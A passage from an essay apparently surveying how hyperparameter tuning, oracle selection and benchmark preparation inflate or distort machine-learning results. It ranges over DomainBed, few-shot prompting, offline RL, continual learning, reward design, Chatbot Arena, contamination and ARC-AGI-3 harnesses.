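In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) returned to the dispute between Adam and SGD, mapping the difference between the two across a range of settings instead of looking for the best setting of each. SGD with momentum was better over a wide range of learning rates and Adam was better at low ones, while ε had almost no effect. This seems to contradict Cooper and colleagues, but Bell and colleagues only tried values of ε up to 0.0001, which are too small to make Adam behave like SGD. The two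 groups probably disagree about ε because they also searched different ranges.

### A defended random search

Cooper and colleagues propose a standard for avoiding this. They imagine a demon that can choose any allowed search, run it any number of times within a time limit, and show only the results that suit it. A way of drawing conclusions meets their standard if the demon can't reliably use it to support both a claim and its opposite within that limit.

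They prove that a modified random search meets this standard:

1. The researcher runs K × R trials with randomly chosen settings.
2. The researcher divides them into R groups of K trials.
3. The researcher draws a conclusion from each group separately, as if it were the whole experiment.
4. If all R groups agree, the researcher accepts the conclusion. Otherwise the researcher concludes nothing.

A demon might get one misleading group by luck, but it would need R of them at once. The guarantee holds if

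R ≥ √(t × e^(γK) / K)

where γ (gamma) limits how much the allowed searches can differ. No set of settings may be more than e^γ times as likely in one allowed search as in another. The number of groups grows only with the square root of t, so an honest researcher can defend against someone with a much larger budget.

However, the number of trials the researcher needs also rises steeply with γ and K. Suppose each group has 10 trials and the demon can run 10,000. If γ is 0.5, so that probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.6, the researcher needs about 3,900 trials. If γ is 1, so that the factor is at most 2.7, the researcher needs about 47,000, which is more than the demon can run.

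Cooper and colleagues state that their defence prevents contradictory conclusions but doesn't guarantee correct ones about which algorithm is better. It also applies only when the searches are similar to one another and the demon has limited time. Their main example doesn't meet the similarity condition. One search kept ε at its usual value and the other included values that the first could never have drawn, so no finite γ covers both.

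They tried a looser version of the defence on that example, with 200 trials for each optimizer. They drew small samples from the trials 10,000 times, recorded the majority conclusion of each sample, and accepted a conclusion if enough samples agreed. SGD did not beat Adam in 79 per cent of the samples, which was enough if they required 75 per cent agreement but not 80. The required level of agreement is therefore one more setting to choose. They had also picked the range for ε, from 10¹⁰ to 10¹², after preliminary runs showed that Adam did best there. Adam behaves like Heavy Ball throughout that range, so the choice of range made a near-tie likely.

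They recommend that researchers explain how they chose their ranges and extend them until performance starts to worsen. This is easier when tuning a learning rate than when eliciting a dangerous capability, where the choices include prompts, tools and further training, and have no natural order or end. An evaluator could honestly report 500 failed prompts without having given the model a tool that a criminal would use, and readers could not infer from that count what the model could do with the tool.

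## Whether the information used for tuning would be available in real use

The four views first disagree about tuning on the target environment, where researchers measure the result they report. Such tuning is harmless if users can repeat it. Melis and colleagues retuned a language model for Wikipedia articles, and anyone who wants to model those has plenty of them to tune on, so the retuned score is a fair guide to what a user would get. But some methods are meant for users who lack certain information. A hospital might buy a scan classifier advertised as working without any labelled scans from the buyer. If the developers chose its settings using labelled scans from the hospital where they tested it, the buyer can't do the same and may end up with a worse classifier.

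Fresh scans from the hospital where the developers tested would not reveal this problem, because the settings do suit that hospital. Reporting how many settings the developers tried would not help the buyer either, because the buyer cannot score even two of them. A ranking of several classifiers would stay correct only if the extra labels had helped them all about equally. Testing in hospitals that the developers had never seen would expose the problem, but people who regard tuning as part of engineering can fairly object that such testing also rules out tuning a buyer could easily do.

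### Labels from the target in domain generalisation

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured how much such labels help in domain generalisation, the field the hospital example belongs to. They assembled DomainBed, a set of seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. They trained on all the domains but one and tested on the one left out, comparing eight specialised algorithms with plain training, which pools the images from all the training domains and minimises the total error. For each test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings for every algorithm. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks.

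They chose among the 20 combinations in three ways. The table shows average accuracies on the unseen domains, in per cent. The last two columns cover one collection, Colored MNIST, and a specialised algorithm called invariant risk minimisation (IRM).

| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training, all collections | Best specialised algorithm, all collections | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
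|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test domain (oracle) | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No specialised algorithm beat plain training by more than a point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. Oracle selection added about two points to most scores, more than the differences between most of the algorithms. A researcher who used oracle selection for a new algorithm but not for the baseline could therefore have reported a clear improvement that did not exist.

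Colored MNIST shows a larger effect. Its handwritten digits are split into two classes and tinted so that colour is a clue to the class, but the strength and direction of the clue vary between domains. IRM is designed to rely only on features whose relation to the answer is the same in every domain, which here means shape. With the oracle, it beat plain training by nearly 12 points. Without the oracle, neither method scored above about 52 per cent, where guessing would give 50, and both fell to around 35 when the researchers chose settings by leaving out each training domain in turn. The best average for a specialised algorithm under the oracle, 69.4, also depended on Colored MNIST. On the other six collections, that algorithm averaged 70.4, slightly below plain training's 70.7.

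*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that many existing methods scored lower in DomainBed than they could have because their settings were chosen on held-out images from the training domains. Those images contain the same misleading clues as the training images, so choosing settings on them can favour a model that uses the clues. This explanation is plausible for Colored MNIST, but a user with no target labels would face the same difficulty.

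Later papers have sometimes overstated what DomainBed found. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits it with revealing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that their plain training beat the best published results, for example scoring 85.7 per cent against 84.5 on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. But they attributed this to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, and wrote that it did not refute the earlier work, since some rival methods might improve with the same techniques.

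Reporting has improved since then. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), for instance, reports using no target data to train, tune or choose a model. Some uses of unavailable information are harder to see. Some methods try to protect minority groups in the data without using information about who belongs to them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that choosing settings by accuracy on the worst-served group requires this information, and counts this as oracle selection.

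Researchers are also still looking for ways to choose models well without target data. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) developed parts of its selection rule on PACS and fixed them before 360 runs on two other datasets. It discloses that one remaining part was not fixed in advance, so it labels some of its comparisons exploratory.

It is unclear whether any specialised algorithm now beats plain training. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three of the DomainBed collections. Its researchers kept most of the network frozen to compare the training objectives alone. Under that restriction, plain training scored only 62.2 per cent on PACS, more than 20 points below the DomainBed figure, so the gains may not carry over to a fully trained network.

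### Labelled examples behind few-shot learning

In few-shot learning, a language model can often do a new task after seeing a handful of examples in its prompt, the text it receives as input. This is attractive because it should work where labelled examples are scarce. Perez, Kiela and Cho objected in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) that researchers had been using large sets of additional labelled examples to choose the wording of the prompt and other settings. They tested what happens when a developer has only the few examples.

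Their main task was recalling facts, such as where Dante was born. They tested nine models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, on 41 kinds of fact. For each kind, they gave the models five examples and had about 12 candidate prompts. They chose a prompt using only those five examples, either by cross-validation or by scoring each example after showing the model only the ones before it.

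Prompts chosen this way were 5 to 7 points less accurate on average than the prompt that did best on held-out examples. They were better than a random pick, but closed only 20 to 40 per cent of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. About a quarter of the time, the chosen prompt was worse than average by about 13 per cent. Using 40 examples instead of 5 made no consistent difference, and neither did using more computation.

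The gap probably overstates the value of the extra labels a little. Perez and colleagues picked the best prompt using the same test examples they scored it on, about 120 for each kind of fact, so some of its lead was luck.

Perez and colleagues also examined ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on a set of eight language tasks. It trains on 32 examples per task, but its developers had used a larger validation set to decide when to stop training and how many words to hide from the model. Perez and colleagues tried 16 combinations of these two settings. The best combination on the validation set averaged 77.2 per cent. The ones they chose using only the 32 examples averaged 73.0 and 73.4 per cent, no better than the 73.9 per cent expected from a random choice.

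That put ADAPET below two earlier methods, which scored 74.1 and 76.8. Perez and colleagues concluded that validation examples can give a false appearance of progress. The comparison is not quite even, because they used the earlier methods' published scores and doubted that the developers of those methods had managed without validation examples either.

The most striking case Perez and colleagues mention is CLIP, an OpenAI image classifier known for its "zero-shot" accuracy on ImageNet, meaning accuracy without any labelled examples of the task. They noticed in the published code that CLIP's developers had tuned the prompts and category names on ImageNet's training set, which has 1.28 million labelled images. The developers reported a 5 per cent gain in accuracy from tuning the prompts.

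Perez and colleagues propose counting every labelled example that influenced any decision. If developers train on 32 examples and use 1,000 more to choose settings, they have used 1,032, and should compare their method with ordinary training on all 1,032. Researchers should also avoid reusing settings that an earlier paper tuned on the same benchmark, since those settings were chosen using that paper's labels. The accuracy figures come from models released in 2019 and 2020, and newer models may depend less on the wording of a prompt, but the counting rule applies to any model.

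### Trial runs behind offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning should need no trial runs in the target environment, but Paine and colleagues found that researchers were using such runs to choose settings. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, showed that the number of runs can change which algorithm looks better. In one comparison, the preferred algorithm changed once researchers could try eight trained agents in the target environment.

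In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) write that earlier work frequently relied on extensive, undocumented trial runs. They distinguish an agent put into use without any trial from one that developers chose after trying several, and say that many papers describe the first but report results for the second. Some papers also set different ranges of settings for each task, which amounts to proposing a different method for each. Jackson and colleagues therefore define a method as an algorithm together with a range for every setting, and require the ranges to be the same for all tasks.

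Their evaluation includes the amount of information used for tuning in the result. They train 20 agents with settings drawn at random from the range and record each agent's scores over many episodes. Then they simulate a developer who has eight of these agents and can run only a limited number of trial episodes. The developer uses a standard rule to choose which agent to try next, and each trial gives the score of one episode. After every trial, they note which agent the developer would choose and look up its true average. They repeat this 500 times to plot expected performance against the number of trials, so users can find the performance to expect for the number of trials they can run. Earlier papers had in effect reported only the performance with unlimited trials.

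Jackson and colleagues ran ten algorithms on nine data sets, and none did well on all of them. Two, ReBRAC and IQL, were competitive overall. ReBRAC was best at some number of trials on five data sets, and IQL on four. On every data set that did not involve walking or running robots, three algorithms that learn a model of the environment and train inside it ranked sixth or lower, and they failed to beat plain imitation of the logged behaviour at any number of trials. Their inventors had originally tested them only on simulated walking or running robots. This looks like environment overfitting, and Jackson and colleagues blame it partly on overfitted settings.

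They also found that a few more trials can make the choice worse. Suppose one agent always scores 80, while three others each score 100 a third of the time and 50 otherwise, an average of 67. A developer who has tried only the first agent will keep it. After one trial of each, the developer will prefer one of the worse agents 70 per cent of the time, because that is how often at least one of the three scores 100. Jackson and colleagues call such agents distractors. Earlier work had missed the effect because it assumed that each trial reveals an agent's true average.

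Some methods also use information from the test environment that isn't in their settings. Earlier algorithms that learned a model of the environment took the rule for ending an episode, such as when the robot has fallen over, directly from the target simulator's code. Jackson and colleagues kept this practice to make their results comparable, but called it unrealistic and urged others to drop it.

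They then combined parts of ReBRAC and IQL into a new algorithm, which outperformed ReBRAC at every number of trials on six of the nine data sets. However, they had chosen those two algorithms for their results on the same nine data sets, so this is weaker evidence for the new algorithm than a test on fresh data sets would be.

Newer work tries to avoid trial runs altogether. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a way of choosing settings from logged data alone, and reports that the trial-based tuning of Jackson and colleagues needed a significant number of runs to find equally good ones. It also notes that rival techniques for judging an agent from logged data have their own settings, which people tune with trial runs, so these techniques can still depend on information from the test environment. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains a controller to decide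 how long buses should wait at stops, chooses among trained controllers by the average reward that each one's own network predicts. A transport company could do that without experimenting on its passengers, though it might choose a poor controller if that controller's network overestimates its performance.

### Knowledge of the future in continual learning

Continual learning systems are built to keep learning for as long as they run, while their circumstances change. In *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025) say that researchers routinely tune these systems in simulators by testing every setting over an agent's whole lifetime and reporting the best result. The operator of a real water treatment plant could not run it for ten years under each of 20 settings and then go back and choose the best.

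*K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, reports experiments in which researchers tuned only on the beginning of an agent's lifetime. In one task, an agent moved a paddle to catch falling objects for 10 million steps, and two of its inputs swapped places every 10,000 steps. The researchers chose settings by performance in the first 100,000 steps, 1 per cent of the lifetime, and then ran new agents with those settings for the full period. The agents used DQN, a standard learning algorithm. They learned quickly at first, but then their performance collapsed. The same happened when they had to balance a pole on a cart, a task that doesn't change over time.

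The selected settings suggest why. Tuning on 1 per cent of the paddle agent's lifetime gave a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on all of it gave 0.0001. In the pole task, tuning on the short trial also gave an agent that explored a tenth as often as the one tuned on a full lifetime. A short trial favours agents that learn fastest, but an agent that changes quickly and rarely tries anything new may do badly later.

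Performance improved in two of the tasks as the researchers lengthened the tuning period, but a longer period did not solve the problem in the third. In that task, agents collected objects in an endless grid, and some of the rewards reversed every 150,000 steps. The researchers tuned on the first 20 per cent of the agents' lifetime, long enough to include both versions of the rewards, but the tuned agents still did worse over their full lifetime than agents with the usual settings.

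Several techniques for keeping a network able to learn reduced the collapse, but which one worked depended on the task. Normalising the signals inside the network worked most consistently for balancing the pole but failed in the grid. Keeping the network's weights near their starting values worked best in the grid but made things worse for a simulated four-legged robot.

In the 2025 paper, every algorithm succeeded equally when researchers tuned over the whole lifetime. When they could tune on only a fraction of it, the recent algorithms designed for continual learning beat the standard ones. Tuning with information that would be unavailable in real use therefore hid a real advantage, whereas on Colored MNIST it created an apparent one. Even if every algorithm is tuned with the same information, the comparison can still give the wrong ranking for users who lack it.

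The size of the fraction is arbitrary, and the experiments test the selection rule as well as the algorithm. An experienced engineer who knew that an agent had to last for years would probably choose a lower learning rate than the one with the best early scores.

In image classification, continual learning usually means learning new categories in stages without forgetting the old ones. In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) applied to this field the argument Cho had helped make about few-shot learning. They tuned each algorithm on one set of categories and evaluated it on another, keeping the number of stages the same. They tried 30 combinations of settings for each algorithm, each with five orderings of the categories, and ran more than 8,000 experiments in all.

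The newer algorithms generally did better than the older ones on the data used for tuning, as their inventors had reported. On the new data, most of the leading algorithms did worse than reported, especially the most recent. Harder pictures might explain a general drop, but not why the newest algorithms were affected most. Cha and Cho also list many well-known papers in which the tuning was done directly on the test data.

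*Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024), by contrast, found little benefit from knowing the later stages on the benchmarks it tested. It compared the usual practice of tuning on all the stages with several realistic alternatives, and no method consistently beat tuning on the first stage alone. This is probably because all the stages of a benchmark come from the same collection of pictures, so the first resembles the rest. Cha and Cho's second set of categories, and the late part of a DQN agent's lifetime, differed more from what the researchers had tuned on. Even when a study has used information that would be unavailable in real use, it takes an experiment to find out whether this affected the result.

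### Rewards adjusted until one algorithm succeeds

Designers of reinforcement learning agents often tune the reward itself. An agent rewarded only for reaching the real goal, such as a destination, may learn slowly, so designers add rewards for intermediate steps and adjust them until the agent does well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function this way. The designer is using knowledge of how one particular algorithm responds to the reward, and anyone who uses the reward with a different algorithm loses that benefit.

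Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps it spends not hungry. A reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents with 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by true score. When they changed the learning rate, or how heavily the agent discounted future rewards, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation).

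They then trained four algorithms with 107 reward functions written by experts. One function had a total score of 232,055 with an algorithm called DDQN and 107 with another called A2C. The researchers had picked this pair for its large difference, which was partly luck. In 30 further runs the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, which is still a large gap. Random variation between runs also lowers the rank correlations, so the rewards probably look somewhat more specialised than they are.

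The experts had written those functions in a second experiment, in which 30 people each spent an hour choosing a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues could assess the results of 22 participants. They judged that 15 had overfitted, because each had earlier tried a reward function that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is loose, and the participants had good reason to specialise, since they could win a bonus for the best agent, not for a reward function that worked with every algorithm.

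More worryingly, 16 of the 30 submitted a reward that did not describe the task correctly in every layout. One person gave the agent 0.3 for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, and the best strategy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever. Of the rewards, 83 per cent were correct when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 per cent were correct when the two were in opposite corners. A designer who happened to get an easy layout could have watched the agent succeed without discovering the mistake.

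The study covers a single toy task with a known true score, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that the true score is hard to define in many real tasks. Specialisation does no harm when someone uses the reward, algorithm and settings together in the same environment, but it matters when researchers use the reward to compare algorithms, because the algorithm the designer had in mind starts with an advantage.

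### When an oracle is good enough

The strongest argument for oracle selection is that it measures what a method could achieve, separately from anyone's ability to find the right settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard an algorithm with no way of choosing its settings as incomplete, but accept that such an algorithm can be a useful step in research and that an oracle is a reasonable way to evaluate it. For example, IRM's 70.2 per cent on Colored MNIST with oracle selection is evidence that the algorithm can learn something that plain training misses, which gives researchers a reason to look for a better selection rule. But neither of the realistic rules found settings that worked, so the result doesn't justify using IRM on a new domain today.

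Oracle selection can also rule methods out. If a method fails even with settings chosen on the target, a better way of choosing them will not fix it, just as no value of λ made the invented robot behave well in the storeroom. The strength of this conclusion depends on how thorough the search was. DomainBed limited its oracle's search, and on one collection plain training scored slightly lower with the oracle than with the realistic rule.

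Some researchers go further and say that the oracle is the more realistic test. *Moment Alignment* (2025) argues that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from the target domain. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from sensor readings, also reports oracle results but calls oracle selection "unattainable in real-world settings". Both could be right, but about different users. A company that wants to classify cartoons can label a few hundred of them, while the maker of a fitness tracker cannot label the movements of every future customer.

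A user who has target labels can also use them in other ways. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to get a cartoon classifier would be to collect some labelled cartoons and train on them, so a method tuned on target labels has to beat that. The user may also have too few labels to reproduce the oracle's model selection. DomainBed's oracle used a fifth of the images in the target domain, and a preliminary analysis by Perez and colleagues suggested that choosing better-than-average settings for ADAPET would take several thousand examples.

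An oracle score is enough when the claim is that good settings exist, or when users will have about as much information about the target as the researchers did and the baselines had it too. Someone trying to misuse a model can usually see whether an attack has worked, so tuning an attack on its target is realistic. A user who needs a safety penalty to protect objects that nobody has listed can't tune the penalty's weight this way in a new room, because checking it would require the list.

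## How much of a benchmark score comes from preparing for the benchmark

A score can mislead even a user who has all the information the developers had, if the developers prepared for the benchmark and the user's work is different. Developers of language models can enter several versions of a model and publish only the best result, train on material that resembles the test, or give the model tools suited to the test. People who see tuning as part of engineering can fairly reply that some of this preparation makes a model more useful. The dispute is therefore partly about how many points preparation adds and how much of that gain carries over to other tasks.

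### Publishing the best of several versions

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site gives each model a strength π, chosen to fit the votes, so that

P(model i beats model j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

It then converts the strengths into scores, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time. Visitors bring new questions every day, so the leaderboard should be hard to overfit.

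In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million votes. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, then published a score only for the version they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had 10. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories. Several of them disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

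The best of several scores is partly luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a company that could publish only the higher score would still benefit. By a rough calculation, the highest score among 27 identical copies with that margin would be about 20 points too high on average.

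The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. The researchers simulated testing larger numbers of versions, but the paper gives inconsistent results. The main text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, while a summary box reports about 100 points from testing 10.

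LMArena, the operator, disputed these figures. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and expected this gain to shrink towards zero as new votes arrive. It denied favouritism, saying it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers let the versions vary. It added that some of that variation would be real differences in quality, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

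The operator is probably right that luck adds little to a score once there are thousands of votes. According to the theory of test-set reuse, the error grows only as √(log k / n) for k versions and n votes if a company fixes its versions in advance. The error could grow faster if the company redesigns the model after each result.

The reply is less convincing for model versions that appeal to Arena's voters but are no better elsewhere. New votes from the same kind of visitor would confirm that advantage, just as more trials in the hallway would confirm that λ = 1 works. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the operator's first response did not address selective publication. He argued that hiding the rejected scores encourages companies to game the system and makes it harder to judge how good they are at building models.

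Under the April 2026 update to its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived after its release. This addresses the luck in private test scores, but companies may still test several versions and select among them, and only they see the scores of the versions they withdraw.

### Training on the benchmark's own kind of data

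Private testing also gives a company more of the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 30 per cent between them. Old questions are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent reappeared word for word in January.

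To measure the effect of such data, the researchers trained three copies of a small language model, each on a different mixture of Arena conversations and other material. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the Arena. Another language model judged the copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

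| Arena conversations in the training mixture | ArenaHard: wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data doubled the win rate on Arena questions and slightly lowered the exam score. LMArena fairly objects that ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human votes, so the experiment can't show how much the data would add on the live leaderboard. The exam's multiple-choice questions could also easily miss an improvement in conversation. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena questions, but it doesn't show whether the model also became more helpful to people who don't use the Arena.

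### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study a broader practice. They call it training on the test task, which means using knowledge of what a benchmark asks for when training a model, without using the test questions themselves. For example, developers may add question-and-answer exercises to the training text, or choose that text according to how well trial models do on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes comparisons misleading when some models have had more of it than others.

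They tested 56 base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet had the further training that makes a chatbot. For each benchmark they fitted the formula

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers were starting to describe this kind of preparation, and 0 for older ones. So θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

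This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before testing on MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems before testing on GSM8K. The advantage fell to half a point on both benchmarks, which was not statistically significant.

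The extra training also changed how the models ranked. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 family beat Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of computation, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families improved with computation at nearly the same rate, and none was clearly best. This helps explain why rankings are less stable for language models than for ImageNet architectures, which researchers can train from scratch on the same images.

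One objection is that training on 600,000 maths problems may have given the older models a mathematical ability they lacked, in which case the newer models really had been better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues largely answer this objection for MMLU with another experiment, which compared two ways of asking the same questions. In the multiple-choice format, the model is given all four answers and picks a letter. In the cloze format, it is given only the question, and the researchers check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. They also used ARC Challenge, a set of school questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

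| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, cloze (points) | Gap, multiple choice (points) | Gap, multiple choice after equal training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models had an advantage only when they could see the answer options. This suggests they were mostly better at taking multiple-choice tests, a skill few jobs require, and didn't know more. Leaked test answers are an unlikely explanation, because the gap appeared on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag as soon as the researchers changed the format to show the options. But changing the format can't show whether test preparation also explains the scores on GSM8K, where a model has to work out the answer itself.

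The same objection applies to a later study of maths training. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, show that the result of equal preparation depends on the choice of training data. One model's accuracy on a set of maths problems varied by more than 16 points across four training collections. They therefore tried a method that needs only one solved example. The model practises on that example, then on the benchmark's questions, and earns a reward when an answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts.

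Specially trained versions of the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 27 points higher than the original on average, according to their developers. Wang and Heckel then prepared all the models, including the original, using reinforcement learning on maths problems. The gap almost vanished, although a version trained on a stronger model's output stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the published gains came from familiarity with the task instead of better reasoning. The models did about equally well on questions held out of the preparation, so they had not simply memorised answers. But some of the special versions had already received similar training, so the original model may have caught up by learning the same skill.

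Comparing models after equal preparation for the benchmark is right for someone who plans to train a model further, as most users of base models do. Someone who will use a model as supplied needs its score without extra preparation, provided the benchmark resembles their work.

### Old questions and rewritten ones

Researchers can measure the effect of familiarity more directly by giving models new questions of the same kind. *VeRA* (2026) compares 16 models on problems from four benchmarks and on new versions that a language model constructed from them. Only the problems from the AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, became harder for the models when rewritten.

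Every model did worse on the rewritten 2024 AIME problems, and average accuracy fell by 14 points. Accuracy fell by only about one point on a control set that was rewritten the same way, which suggests that the rewriting itself did not make the problems much harder. When two other language models wrote the new versions, accuracy fell by 13 and 15 points on the 2024 problems and by 6 to 7 points on the 2025 ones. If familiarity caused the drop, one would expect it to be larger for the 2024 problems, which had been in circulation for a year longer.

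*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) found similar drops for coding agents when it compared scores on 89 programming tasks with scores on versions that had different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8 to 68.0. Some of the drop could be because the altered tasks were harder.

The same paper has stronger evidence that some developers' training data contained the test questions themselves. The researchers gave four base models a test question and let them keep writing after they had answered it. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with the official answers, though neither was in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base even reproduced a spelling mistake. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting as wrong every question it had reproduced.

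| Base model | HumanEval coding problems reproduced | Original average | Average with reproduced questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction moved ERNIE from first place to last. But it is harsh, because a model that has memorised a problem may also be able to solve it. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to below 4, which must greatly understate its programming ability. The last column gives a minimum for each model, so the true order of the four is unknown. Still, the finding weakens the case for relying on rankings. Image classifiers kept their order through years of benchmark reuse, but there is little reason to expect the same of models when only some have seen the answers.

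Questions that people write after a model's training has ended avoid this problem, but there are seldom enough of them. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), which tests nine models on puzzles written by people, had only 56 puzzles dated after its main cutoff, which gave a standard error of about 7 points per model. Some models did worse on the recent puzzles, but there were too few puzzles to tell whether this was because the models were less familiar with them or because the puzzles were harder.

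### Harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3

Developers can also prepare for a benchmark without changing the model, by adapting its harness, the prompts, memory and tools that let it act in an environment. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, is the best-documented case of how much a harness can affect a score.

Each of its environments is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The score for a completed level depends on the number of actions:

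level score = (actions by a typical successful person / actions by the model)²

A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1 per cent. The score for a game is an average of its level scores, with later levels counting for more. Twenty-five games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning that the organisers use them to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for competitions.

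*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting means preparing for particular public games and then reporting scores on those games. To illustrate this, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying human moves. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for instance by training on thousands of imitations or by writing useful strategies into the harness. A developer who did this might do well on hidden games too, but the foundation still considers it overfitting because it wants to measure how models handle problems nobody has prepared them for, which Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation.

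The foundation therefore decided to test models for its official leaderboard without specially built harnesses. It gave them a prompt of a few sentences telling them they were playing a game and should try to win. In March 2026 the best of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games.

The decision rested partly on an experiment in which the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write and run Python code to search its record of earlier moves, which in these games soon grows too long for a model to keep in full. With this harness, a model had solved all three target games in about as many actions as people needed.

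On a variant of another game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On BP35, it scored 0.0 per cent with or without the harness.

The three target games the harness was built on did not include TR87 or BP35. It transferred almost perfectly to TR87 and failed completely on BP35, which is evidence that performance can carry over to other games but doesn't always. Two games are too few to tell which outcome is more common, although the foundation describes the results in general as sharply divided between high and low scores. The foundation nevertheless concludes that performance on games the designers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't. Some press reports gave the same account, describing TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unknown one, though neither was a target game.

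The experiment does support another of the foundation's conclusions. The same model went from zero to 97 per cent on TR87, so it must have been able to read the grid and use the controls.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

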